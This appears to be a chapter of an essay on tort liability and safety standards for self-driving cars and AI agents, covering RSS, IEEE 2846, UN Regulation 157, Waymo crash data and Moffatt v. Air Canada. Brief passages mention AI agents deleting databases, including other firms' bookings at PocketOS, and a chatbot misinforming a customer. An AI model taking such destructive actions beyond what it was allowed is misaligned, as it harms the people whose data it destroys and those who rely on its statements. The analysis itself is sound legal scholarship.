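In the model, an agent is responsible for an accident if it broke the rules of proper response, so a car that follows them is, by definition, never at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules, and that when nothing blocks anyone's view, at least one party to any collision must have broken them. Neither result shows that a car which follows the rules has taken reasonable care as a court would understand it. Showing that requires rules that match people's judgements about particular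 cases, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do adjust theirs for this purpose. For example, if a car rolls back down a hill and hits the car behind it, they do not blame the car behind.

Even a correct verdict under RSS would show only whether the car's conduct fell short, not whether an engineer deserves blame or who must pay. If both cars broke the rules, RSS makes both responsible but does not set their shares, which a court applying comparative fault would have to decide. The verdict also does not depend on whether the car detected the danger. A car that follows too closely because it never detected the vehicle ahead breaks the same rule as one that detects it but follows too closely to save time.

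### A pedestrian behind a parked car

The minimum distance does not protect a person the car cannot see. The most cautious car would assume that someone might dash out from behind every parked car, but it could barely move along an ordinary street.

RSS therefore sets limits on how fast a hidden road user may reasonably be moving. The car must be ready for anyone within those limits, but may assume that nobody will exceed them. So Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a car to assume that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not suddenly jump into the road. Once she is visible, the car must respond properly and try to avoid her. But if she ran out too close for it to stop, it is not responsible for hitting her.

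Suppose a child runs out 8 metres ahead of a car that needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 36 km/h, the car needs about 11 metres to stop and hits the child at about 26 km/h. At 22 km/h, it stops in just over 5 metres. The car could not have braked better at 36 km/h, so whether it was careless depends on whether it should already have been going more slowly. That depends on whether a child running out was reasonably foreseeable on that street.

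RSS leaves this to whoever sets the limits. The limits can vary with the place, so a regulator could require cars to expect running children outside a primary school but not beside a highway. A careful human driver would also slow down if a ball rolled out from between two parked cars, but a self-driving car would do so only if its engineers had thought of such clues and changed its assumptions to match.

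Visible pedestrians get more protection, because a car must brake for someone who steps into the road while it still has room to stop, even if she has no right of way. A car with a green light may drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and is not responsible if she steps out too late for it to stop. Elaine Herzberg had no right of way when the Uber car hit her in Tempe, but she was already crossing when the car was far enough away to stop, so this rule would have required it to brake.

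Hidden obstacles can also lead to crashes for which nobody is responsible under RSS. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance on a highway. The leading car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the following car hits that vehicle. The following driver was entitled to assume that the leading driver was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leading driver broke that rule but did not collide with anything, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether they can blame her. Negligence law would have less difficulty, because a driver whose carelessness foreseeably caused a crash can be liable for it even if she was not in the collision.

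### Objections and replies

The proof works for any values of the parameters, so it cannot show which values are right. If b₂ is 8 m/s² and the leading car brakes at 9 m/s², the following car may hit it without being responsible. Whoever chose the value of b₂ decided that drivers need not expect such hard braking. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates part of RSS into formal logic, says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

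Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that the values involve a choice, and argue that regulators should make it. This is a good reply insofar as a published limit is open to public debate, unlike the one-second braking delay that Uber's engineers chose for their test cars. But RSS gives a regulator little help in choosing. The Hand formula compares the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss, and none of these appears in the distance formula. In effect, RSS treats any behaviour within its limits as certain and anything beyond them as impossible, so a regulator would have to weigh the risks before setting the limits.

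Another objection is that the proof covers only the car's decisions and assumes that it perceives the road correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, proposing at least two independent systems for detecting each object so that one can catch what the other misses. If each system missed a dangerous object once in about 30,000 hours, and their errors were independent, both would miss the same object only about once in a billion hours. That is roughly the fatality rate they aim for, and they think developers could test for it with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

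The calculation is reliable only if the two systems fail independently. Heavy rain might affect both at once, as might an object that is new to both. Detecting an object also doesn't guarantee that the car will interpret it correctly. The Uber car's sensors, for example, detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. Later researchers have tried to include uncertain perception in the model itself. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites some of this work.

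A car can also be so cautious that it holds up traffic. At 30 m/s (about 67 mph), the assumptions in the worked example require a gap of 83 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers often leave much less than 45 metres at this speed. Other drivers would probably keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time.

They reply that they designed RSS to avoid this. A car may change lanes even when other drivers will need to adjust, because it may count on them to respond reasonably. Self-driving cars can also respond faster and brake harder than people, which shortens the distances they need. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, likewise claims that it allows agile driving without blocking traffic.

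The formula supports this only for some values. Assuming that the following car will brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 reduces the safe distance from 83 metres to 21. A regulator worried about traffic can therefore always get a shorter distance by assuming better brakes or gentler drivers, but the car is then more likely to meet a situation its assumptions do not cover. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Because of it, their replies to the complaints about safety and about traffic cannot both be fully satisfying for the same set of values.

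### Standard assumptions: IEEE 2846

IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, took up the idea that a car's safety depends on what it assumes about others. According to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*, Intel offered RSS as the starting point for a working group led by Jack Weast, who was in charge of automated vehicle standards at Mobileye. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, a 2020 presentation, gives the maximum braking of a leading car (b₂ in the distance formula) as an example of what the group had to consider.

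The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, appeared in 2022. For a set of common traffic situations, it lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about the "reasonably foreseeable behavior" of other road users. It does not require anyone to use RSS. Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* reports that about 30 organisations, with one vote each, adopted the standard, and that Weast called it "a minimum bar and baseline" for governments to build on.

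The standard specifies which assumptions to make, but the developer still needs values for them. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* gives methods for finding these values, depending on the road and the situation. The working group's page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, warns that following the recommended practice "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

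IEEE 2846 could still matter in a negligence case. A company that had never considered how hard the car in front might brake would struggle to explain why it ignored a published standard. Following the standard would give a company some evidence of care, but not a complete defence.

### Preventable collisions: UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for approving cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on certain roads until they ask the driver to take over. It came into force in January 2021 and, according to the United Nations treaty record, has 57 parties. These roads must ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change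 lanes to reach a safe stopping place if the driver does not respond.

The regulation forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It also requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, which is almost the same as the fifth rule of RSS. But the regulation sets the following distance differently. Up to 60 km/h, it multiplies the car's speed by a time gap that grows from 1 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, an ordinary car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead, whereas RSS would require about 33 metres with the values from the worked example. Above 60 km/h, each country's own traffic rules apply.

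To comply, the system must keep this distance and also avoid hitting a leading car that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in too close. A manufacturer cannot assume gentler braking, even though the RSS formula would allow it.

For cars that cut in, the regulation specifies which collisions the system has to prevent. The other car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time left before a collision must be longer than

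relative speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

If the system's car is travelling 10 m/s faster than the one cutting in, the regulation requires it to avoid a collision when it has more than about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres, to spare. With less time, it must still reduce the danger, but it may not be able to avoid a crash. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation also provides two models of human driving to separate preventable from unpreventable situations on motorways, so a careful driver's abilities help to determine what the system must do.

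The regulation makes a similar distinction for pedestrians. When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed person who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. Manufacturers must design for this even though pedestrians are banned from these roads. If a person suddenly appears from behind an obstacle, the system must try to minimise the risk but need not always succeed.

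### The careful and competent driver

The United Kingdom has chosen a standard closer to that of the reasonable person. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which it will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), the principles must aim to make approved vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The law already uses this benchmark for human driving, according to the government's research page, *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

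The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 in a consultation called *Automated vehicles* (2026). It proposes a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, not a higher one. This is still a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The draft's ten principles include that vehicles should obey traffic laws, predict and respond to hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, take particular care around vulnerable road users, and drive themselves only within the limits for which they were designed.

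These principles cover more than RSS does. A car that could not recognise pedestrians at night would fail the principle on hazards, however well it reacted to the objects it did recognise. But the principles are much less exact. An engineer can calculate whether a 30-metre gap satisfies RSS, but people can disagree about what counts as "timely and contextually appropriate action". Members of the public in government workshops also found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority has tried to define the same phrase for lane-keeping systems. It describes a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

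The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in England, Wales and Scotland, had earlier considered three standards for how safe a vehicle should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The second is close to what RSS aims for, but the Commissions' respondents could not agree on any of the three.

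Some respondents to a later call for evidence thought the careful and competent standard was too low for machines with better sensors and faster reactions. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that inventing one could delay vehicles that would save lives. It also rejected a numerical target for now, partly because too few self-driving vehicles are operating in Britain to provide the data.

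The same question arises when engineers translate traffic rules into code. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) rewrites some of the Highway Code's rules on junctions in a form that both people and software can read. One rule requires drivers to stop at a stop line and then wait for a "safe gap". Unlike the stop, the gap is not easy to express in logic. A formula like the one in RSS could supply a distance, but someone would have to choose its parameters. Sartor and colleagues argue that fairness requires one code of conduct for human and automated drivers. RSS also applies the same rules to both kinds of driver, but would let a machine with faster reactions follow more closely than a person. That seems compatible with a common duty of care, as long as the shorter distance leaves everyone else just as safe.

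A new UN regulation on automated driving may bring these approaches together. It would require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and the UK government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply the comparison, but could choose their own method or combine several. A manufacturer could use RSS as part of its evidence, but would still have to show that the car perceives the road well enough and that the assumptions suit the country where it drives.

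The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers. The statement's main purpose is to help decide which vehicles may go on the road, but the government also expects its principles to help it judge, after a collision, whether the vehicle drove as it should have and whether to impose a sanction.

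## Judging a machine by its accident rate

The safe-distance rule judges a car by how it behaves at each moment, but two law professors would give more weight to how often a machine causes harm. Ryan Abbott would choose which kind of liability applies to the machine's supplier based on whether the machine has a good safety record, and Mihailis Diamantis would use the record to decide whether the machine was negligent.

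### The reasonable computer

Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that American law discourages automation, even where it would prevent accidents, by treating people and machines differently. A driver who injures someone usually has to pay only if he was careless. The supplier of a self-driving car that causes the same injury is probably strictly liable, so the victim need not prove carelessness.

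He proposes that if a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, it should be liable only for negligence. The court would then ask whether the machine acted as a reasonable person would have in that situation, instead of looking for a defect in its design. If it did not, the supplier would pay. With a good record, the supplier faces a more lenient rule, but the record does not settle any particular case. A car with an excellent record could still be negligent if it ran a red light.

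Abbott's more radical proposal is that courts should compare a human defendant with a machine once machines are safer than people and practical to use. In his example, someone driving at 40 mph on a dry road hits a child who runs out 150 feet ahead. If the same model of car stops in about 100 feet when software is driving, the human driver is liable.

The driver may have been as alert as anyone could expect. If the software takes half a second to respond, the car travels 29 feet before braking and another 71 while braking, so it stops in 100 feet. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels 88 feet before braking, so with the same brakes he needs 159 feet to stop and hits the child.

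Abbott accepts that this would make people almost strictly liable, but points out that the law already treats below-average people this way. In Vaughan v. Menlove, an English case from 1837, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land although his neighbour repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire. It did, and the court rejected his lawyers' argument that a man of below-average intelligence should not have to meet an ordinary person's standard. Abbott thinks the same reasoning will apply when good drivers become below average compared with computers, since it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a computer ran her over.

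The two cases are less alike than Abbott suggests. The owner of the haystack could have met the ordinary standard by listening to his neighbour, but no amount of effort will let a driver respond as fast as software. Drivers can be sure of meeting the standard only if they stop driving. Abbott is content with this result, because people who value driving could continue at their own risk, and he expects the cost of insurance to persuade most of the others to stop.

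He also limits the rule to cases where the injured person can prove that a machine could have done the task and that it was practicable for the defendant to use one. A driver would still be judged by the human standard if self-driving cars were unavailable or far too expensive, or if, for example, a regulation required a human operator.

Abbott rejects a test that might seem simpler, which is to keep the reasonable person and say that she would have let the car drive itself. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person overall but only half as safe as a person on ice. A woman driving manually hits black ice and crashes, although she drove as well as a reasonable person could. If the court asks whether self-driving cars are generally safer, she is liable for having driven at all, even though she was the safer driver on ice. If it asks what the computer would have done on the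 ice, she probably isn't liable, because the computer would probably have crashed too.

Eventually courts would compare machines with other machines. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, for example, a court could consider how quickly self-driving Volvos stop. Abbott leaves open whether the benchmark should be the customary, average or safest technology, and the choice could decide the case. If most cars stop in 100 feet and the best in 85, a car that needs 95 meets the customary standard but not the one set by the safest technology.

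Stopping distances suit his proposal because engineers can measure them. He expects computers to be more predictable than people, so that a court can work out what a reasonable computer would have done. His reasoning is less convincing for a language model that deletes a database in 40 of 100 identical trials, because a court would first have to decide how often a reasonable computer may fail.

### A threshold that moves

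In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) thinks that comparing machines with reasonable people sets too low a standard, since machines can and should do better at many tasks. There are often too few machines to compare them only with each other. He would therefore compare each system with all the people and machines that do the same kind of thing, and call it negligent if it causes injuries more often than the whole group does on average.

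Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and machines have 1 on average. If machines drive a share *s* of all miles, the threshold is

4 × (1 − s) + 1 × s

The table follows one system that has 3 crashes per million miles and is too small to affect the average.

| Share of miles driven by machines | Threshold | The system with 3 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | Passes |
| 10% | 3.7 | Passes |
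| 50% | 2.5 | Negligent |
| 90% | 1.3 | Negligent |

The system becomes negligent once machines drive more than a third of all miles, even though its driving hasn't changed. Diamantis regards this as an advantage, because the legal standard rises as the technology improves. He also claims that firms would have an incentive to release every system that makes us safer overall, and no others.

Whether that claim holds depends on which drivers a new system replaces. When machines drive half of all miles, a system with 3 crashes fails the test. If it replaces human drivers, who have 4, it still prevents accidents, so the rule discourages a system that would make the roads safer. It causes accidents if it replaces better machines. The rule is right when new systems replace people and machines in proportion to the miles they drive, but early customers may mostly be people who would otherwise drive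 themselves.

The average is also an odd benchmark for reasonable care. The combined rate is lenient at first, because it includes crashes that people cause by texting at the wheel, but it may later become too strict. Suppose machines do all the driving and three equally common systems have 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 crashes per million miles. The threshold is 1.0, so the third system is negligent however carefully its developer built it. Everyone can meet the ordinary standard of care at once, but some system will always be worse than average unless all have the same crash rate.

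Small differences near the threshold would also have large consequences. If the threshold is 3.7 crashes per million miles, the owner of a fleet that drives 10 million miles owes nothing after 36 crashes, but after 38 is liable for all of them, including those nobody could have prevented.

### Waymo's record

The largest set of crash figures for cars without a human driver comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

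| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval for Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 0.002 to 0.032 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 0.23 to 0.37 |

The intervals in the last column show how much chance might have affected each rate. They are calculated with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, from the number of crashes that its percentages imply. For serious injuries that number is only 3, compared with about 58 for average human drivers. If we treat the human figure as exact, the true reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The estimated reduction has changed little as the mileage has grown, from 92 percent at about 170 million miles to 94 percent at more than 220 million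 in the June update by Waymo (2026).

The human benchmark is harder to measure. It comes from police reports about passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are on those measures.

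Waymo chose these methods and has an interest in the result. When the total was about 170 million miles, the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins reported that some safety advocates considered the data incomplete. One gap is that Waymo counts a serious injury only if a police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed serious-injury crashes would double the count, although the reduction would still be about 90 percent. Outsiders can check much of the rest, because the crash data come from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, and Waymo publishes the report numbers.

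The comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a Waymo swerved and made two other cars collide, the crash would not count, just as police data would not count a human driver who did the same. The comparison does include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Nearly half of the injury crashes, 88 of about 183, were rear-end collisions, with the Waymo either in front or behind. The reduction in this category is 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections. We would expect this pattern if other drivers often run into Waymos from behind, but the totals alone do not prove it.

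On these figures, Waymo would easily pass Diamantis's test. Even if it were the only company with self-driving cars and drove 90 percent of all miles, the threshold for injury crashes would fall to about 0.98 per million miles, still above Waymo's 0.67.

Whether a company is found negligent might depend on where it operates. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If courts treated each city separately, a system with 3 injury crashes per million miles in both would be negligent in Phoenix but not in San Francisco. If courts combined the two, a company could improve its average by driving more in places where it does well. "The same type of conduct" therefore needs a careful definition for the rule to be fair.

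### A good average and a careless act

In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the interviewer asked about a self-driving car that malfunctions and kills someone although its overall record is better than the baseline. Diamantis confirmed that the company would not be liable. By the same reasoning, Trudy Perez's claim in Arizona would fail, no matter how badly the robot in her case reversed, if Starship's delivery robots injure fewer people than human couriers do.

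Courts do not judge people by their accident rates. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient is negligent even if she has operated safely for thirty years. Her record may make it less likely that she was careless on this occasion, but it does not excuse her if she was.

Unlike a surgeon's, a machine's behaviour in one accident comes from a design that also governs millions of other situations. This difference supports Diamantis's argument, because a change that would have prevented the accident might cause others. Uber's engineers, for example, worried that faster emergency braking would produce more false alarms. Judging a rule only by the one time it failed can be misleading.

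But the company may still have neglected a change that would have improved the design overall. Suppose its cars drive 100 million miles a year and have 1 crash per million miles, against a threshold of 3.7. Its engineers know that one software fault causes 30 of the 100 crashes, each of which costs $100,000. Repairing the fault would cost $1 million, have no side effects, and prevent $3 million of harm a year, so the Hand formula requires the repair. Under Diamantis's rule, the company can leave the fault in place and owe nothing, even though its managers know about it. Competitors' improvements would eventually lower the threshold, but 30 avoidable crashes would happen every year until then.

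Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that the type of mistake matters as well as the number. She asks whether people could understand a machine's mistake, work around it and limit the damage. Pedestrians know that drivers may not see them at night, so they can wear something bright. They cannot protect themselves in this way against a car that occasionally mistakes a particular pattern on a jacket for open road. Two systems with the same crash rate could therefore differ a great deal in how well other people can protect themselves.

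A separate standard for machines also changes what the law protects. If a human driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist has a claim because the driver owed her reasonable care, however safely he drives elsewhere. If a machine does the same and her claim depends on the machine's average accident rate, she loses that protection just because a machine hit her. Judging both by what a reasonable driver would have done at that light would give her the same protection in both cases.

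Defenders of a separate standard can answer that it serves future victims better. *Tort Law for Robots* (Guerra and Pi, 2024) uses an economic model of accidents to compare liability rules at different stages of a technology. It finds that a tailored negligence standard gives the best incentives to take care when only part of the market has adopted an automated technology. This supports adapting the standard to machines, but better incentives for manufacturers do not resolve the cyclist's complaint, which is about what she is owed.

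A common standard can also demand more of machines than Diamantis fears it would. The Hand formula can require precautions that are easy for a machine and impossible for a person, such as watching in every direction at once. A court could treat a careful human's conduct as the minimum and require more wherever the machine could easily have done more. Or a legislature could use the crash rate to decide whether a company was at fault and still make its insurer compensate everyone its cars injure. The cyclist would then recover her losses, though nobody would acknowledge that the car should have stopped.

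### Machines without a record

Diamantis's combined rate provides a benchmark even when there are few machines to compare, but a system that has just entered service has too little crash data to measure against it. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, whereas average human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance. A system no safer than those drivers would still have had none about 15 percent of the time. A new system would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below the overall human rate of 0.21 per million miles.

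Deaths are rarer, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a machine would need about 300 million miles without one to show it does better. Software updates make this harder, because miles driven by an old version are only partial evidence about a new one. A company that updated its cars every few months might never collect enough miles for any single version.

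Someone has to bear the cost of accidents until a new machine has a safety record. Abbott's approach is the more cautious one, because the supplier stays strictly liable until it shows that its machine is safer. If a court instead assumed that a new system was reasonable until its record proved otherwise, the first victims would go uncompensated while evidence from their accidents accumulated.

Outside driving, there may be no suitable unit for measuring accident rates. Crashes per mile is a useful measure because a mile driven by software is similar to a mile driven by a person. A coding agent might run hundreds of commands in a task that takes a human engineer ten, so it could look safer than the engineer per command and more dangerous per task. Companies also have no general duty to report how often their staff delete the wrong database, so the human figures in the average would be guesswork.

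### Rare and grave harms

A crash rate counts every crash in a category equally, regardless of severity. Suppose one system has 3 crashes per million miles that each cost $2,000, and another has 1 that costs $500,000. The first causes $6,000 of harm per million miles and the second causes $500,000, but a rule that only counts crashes would rank the second as safer. Waymo's data show how much severity can vary. In 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

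Any single limit on the probability of harm has the same problem, as Ashton's example of the broken window and the death shows. If the window costs $400 and we value a life at $10 million, a 0.5 percent chance of each gives expected losses of $2 and $50,000. A single limit would either forbid children to play ball near a house or permit acts that cause one death in every 200 attempts.

The Hand formula corrects this, but it still leaves out something most people care about. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives three bets with the same expected value. The payoffs are in units of value, not dollars, so the example does not depend on a second million dollars being worth less than the first.

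| Bet | If you win | If you lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% chance of gaining 10 | 50% chance of losing 1 | 4.5 |
| B | 50% chance of gaining 1,000,010 | 50% chance of losing 1,000,001 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of gaining 5,499,999 | Otherwise lose 1 | 4.5 |

Someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer A, B or C over the others. Most people would take A and refuse B, because B would ruin them half the time. C almost guarantees a small loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues call a person risk averse if she will accept a lower expected value for more certainty, and they focus on people who do so to avoid the worst outcomes. In one set of lottery experiments they cite, between 56 and 81 percent of participants were risk averse, and 6 to 15 percent preferred risk.

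Reversing bet C gives the kind of risk that matters most for safety. Suppose an agent gains 5 on almost every task but has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each time of losing 499,995. The expected value is again 4.5. After 100,000 tasks, there is still a 90 percent chance that the loss has never happened and the agent's record looks perfect. Past accidents are therefore very little help in judging such a system. An assessor would have to estimate the danger from its design and from tests, and then decide how much extra weight to give the worst case. That decision depends on an attitude to risk, so it can't be made from the record or the expected value alone.

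### Whose attitude to risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the philosopher Johanna Thoma three views about what attitude to risk an agent should have when it acts for a user. On the deferential view, the agent should adopt the user's attitude. On the required view, there is one correct attitude, whatever the user prefers. The permissive view allows any reasonable attitude, including the agent's own, which for a machine would normally be one its developer chose.

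They connect these views to what the agent is for. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in a user's name is a proxy, and it represents her badly if it takes chances she never would, so deference is the most plausible view for it. Other agents are more like tools that people use to get a good result. Someone saving for retirement may prefer the safe choice every time and end up with much less money than she wanted. A financial adviser often does better by offering her a balanced package than by copying her caution in each decision.

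How much a mismatch matters also depends on why the user is cautious. Suppose an adviser secretly gambles a careful client's savings and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If she was cautious only as a way to get money, she has lost nothing she values. If she also cares whether her savings are put at risk, the adviser has harmed her even though he won. Clatterbuck and colleagues treat both interpretations as possible, so an agent that asks only how much money the user wants has not learned enough to act for her.

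Deference to people's choices must also have limits. One argument is that it would be unacceptable to build a self-driving car that copies drivers who go 30 mph over the speed limit or cut across lanes of traffic. In a milder case, a client wants to put all his savings into cryptocurrency, and his adviser cannot stop him but does not have to help.

The investor risks his own savings, but the driver endangers other people, who never agreed to it. This difference doesn't appear in the three bets because the same person wins and loses. If a user took bet B and a stranger bore the loss, the stranger could object even if the user was comfortable with the risk. An agent can therefore follow its user's attitude to risk only where the user bears the consequences. For risks to other people, the agent needs a limit that its user cannot relax.

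It is less clear how cautious that limit should be. Clatterbuck and colleagues report the philosopher Lara Buchak's suggestion that someone deciding for several people, or for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown, must adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This standard is more demanding than the Hand formula, which is neutral about risk and treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $1,000. It would also make agents slower and more expensive, because they would stop to check more often.

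Many tasks put both the user and other people at risk. A founder who is willing to risk his own prototype can reasonably tell a coding agent to work fast and skip confirmations. But if his database also holds bookings for other firms' customers, as it did at PocketOS, he cannot accept the risk on their behalf, and the agent should ask before it deletes anything.

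## Air Canada's chatbot: who owes the duty of care

An agent with access to other firms' bookings should ask before deleting them, but no court can make the agent pay damages if it doesn't, so the legal duty has to rest on someone else. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada owed a duty of care to a customer who got wrong advice from its chatbot.

### A refund the airline did not offer

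Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover completed trips.

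Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund six days later. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the refund, and Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Negligence law allows people to recover purely financial losses like Moffatt's only in limited circumstances. The duty came from the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer.

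Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable and rejected it, reasoning that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

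The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. If an employee had given the same wrong answer by telephone, the airline would ordinarily have been liable. To escape liability, Air Canada needed to show that the chatbot was not acting on its behalf, but a support chatbot on a company's own website plainly acts for that company.

The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but it did not explain why a customer should trust that page over the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another. The tribunal did not examine how the chatbot was built or tested, because Air Canada gave it no information about this. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The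 finding of carelessness therefore rests on the chatbot's wrong answer and the lack of any explanation for it.

Under the Hand formula, the finding seems fair. Suppose the chatbot misled 100 passengers a year and each lost about $650. The expected loss would be $65,000 a year, far more than it would cost the airline to have an employee spend a few days comparing the chatbot's answers with its policies.

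Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal did not need to decide which employee, if any, was to blame. Its decisions do not bind courts. The case was also easy in one respect, because the company had put the chatbot on its own website to describe its own policy. Who owes the duty is harder to say when a machine does something that nobody at the company chose, using a model that another firm built.

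### Risky agents without intentions

The tribunal's approach resembles a more general one that two American law professors, Ayres and Balkin, defend in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They compare AI programs to agents that act for people and create risks, but intend nothing. They argue that the people and companies that use the programs, not the programs themselves, are responsible for the harm, and that the law should judge these users by objective standards, such as reasonable care.

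They describe three ways in which people can be liable. Someone who uses a program can be liable for what it does on her behalf, as an employer is for what an employee does. She can also be liable for failing to train or supervise it properly. And someone who hosts a program for others to use can be liable if a reasonable person would have known it might cause harm. In each case, a company should not owe less care because it has replaced a person with a machine. If a human adviser would have owed a client the highest standard of loyalty and care, a company that gives the advice through a program owes the same.

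Their proposal goes further in cases where liability normally depends on what the wrongdoer knew. In the United States, a person who makes a false and damaging statement about a public figure is liable only if he knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model that generates a false criminal record for a politician has no knowledge in this sense, so a court applying the usual test could find nobody liable. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the model's designers took reasonable care, for example in choosing training data, filtering outputs and testing for false accusations. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't investigate before it answers.

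This gives companies less protection than human speakers have. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law protects human speakers because fear of being sued could stop people from saying valuable things, whereas a program has no freedom to lose and feels no fear. But its developer may fear being sued, and could block accurate answers about politicians' misconduct along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin consider the interests of people who want such answers, and note that the law does not excuse a deliberate liar just because people want to hear him. That is true, but the difficult case is an honest mistake, which the law does excuse when a person makes it about a public figure.

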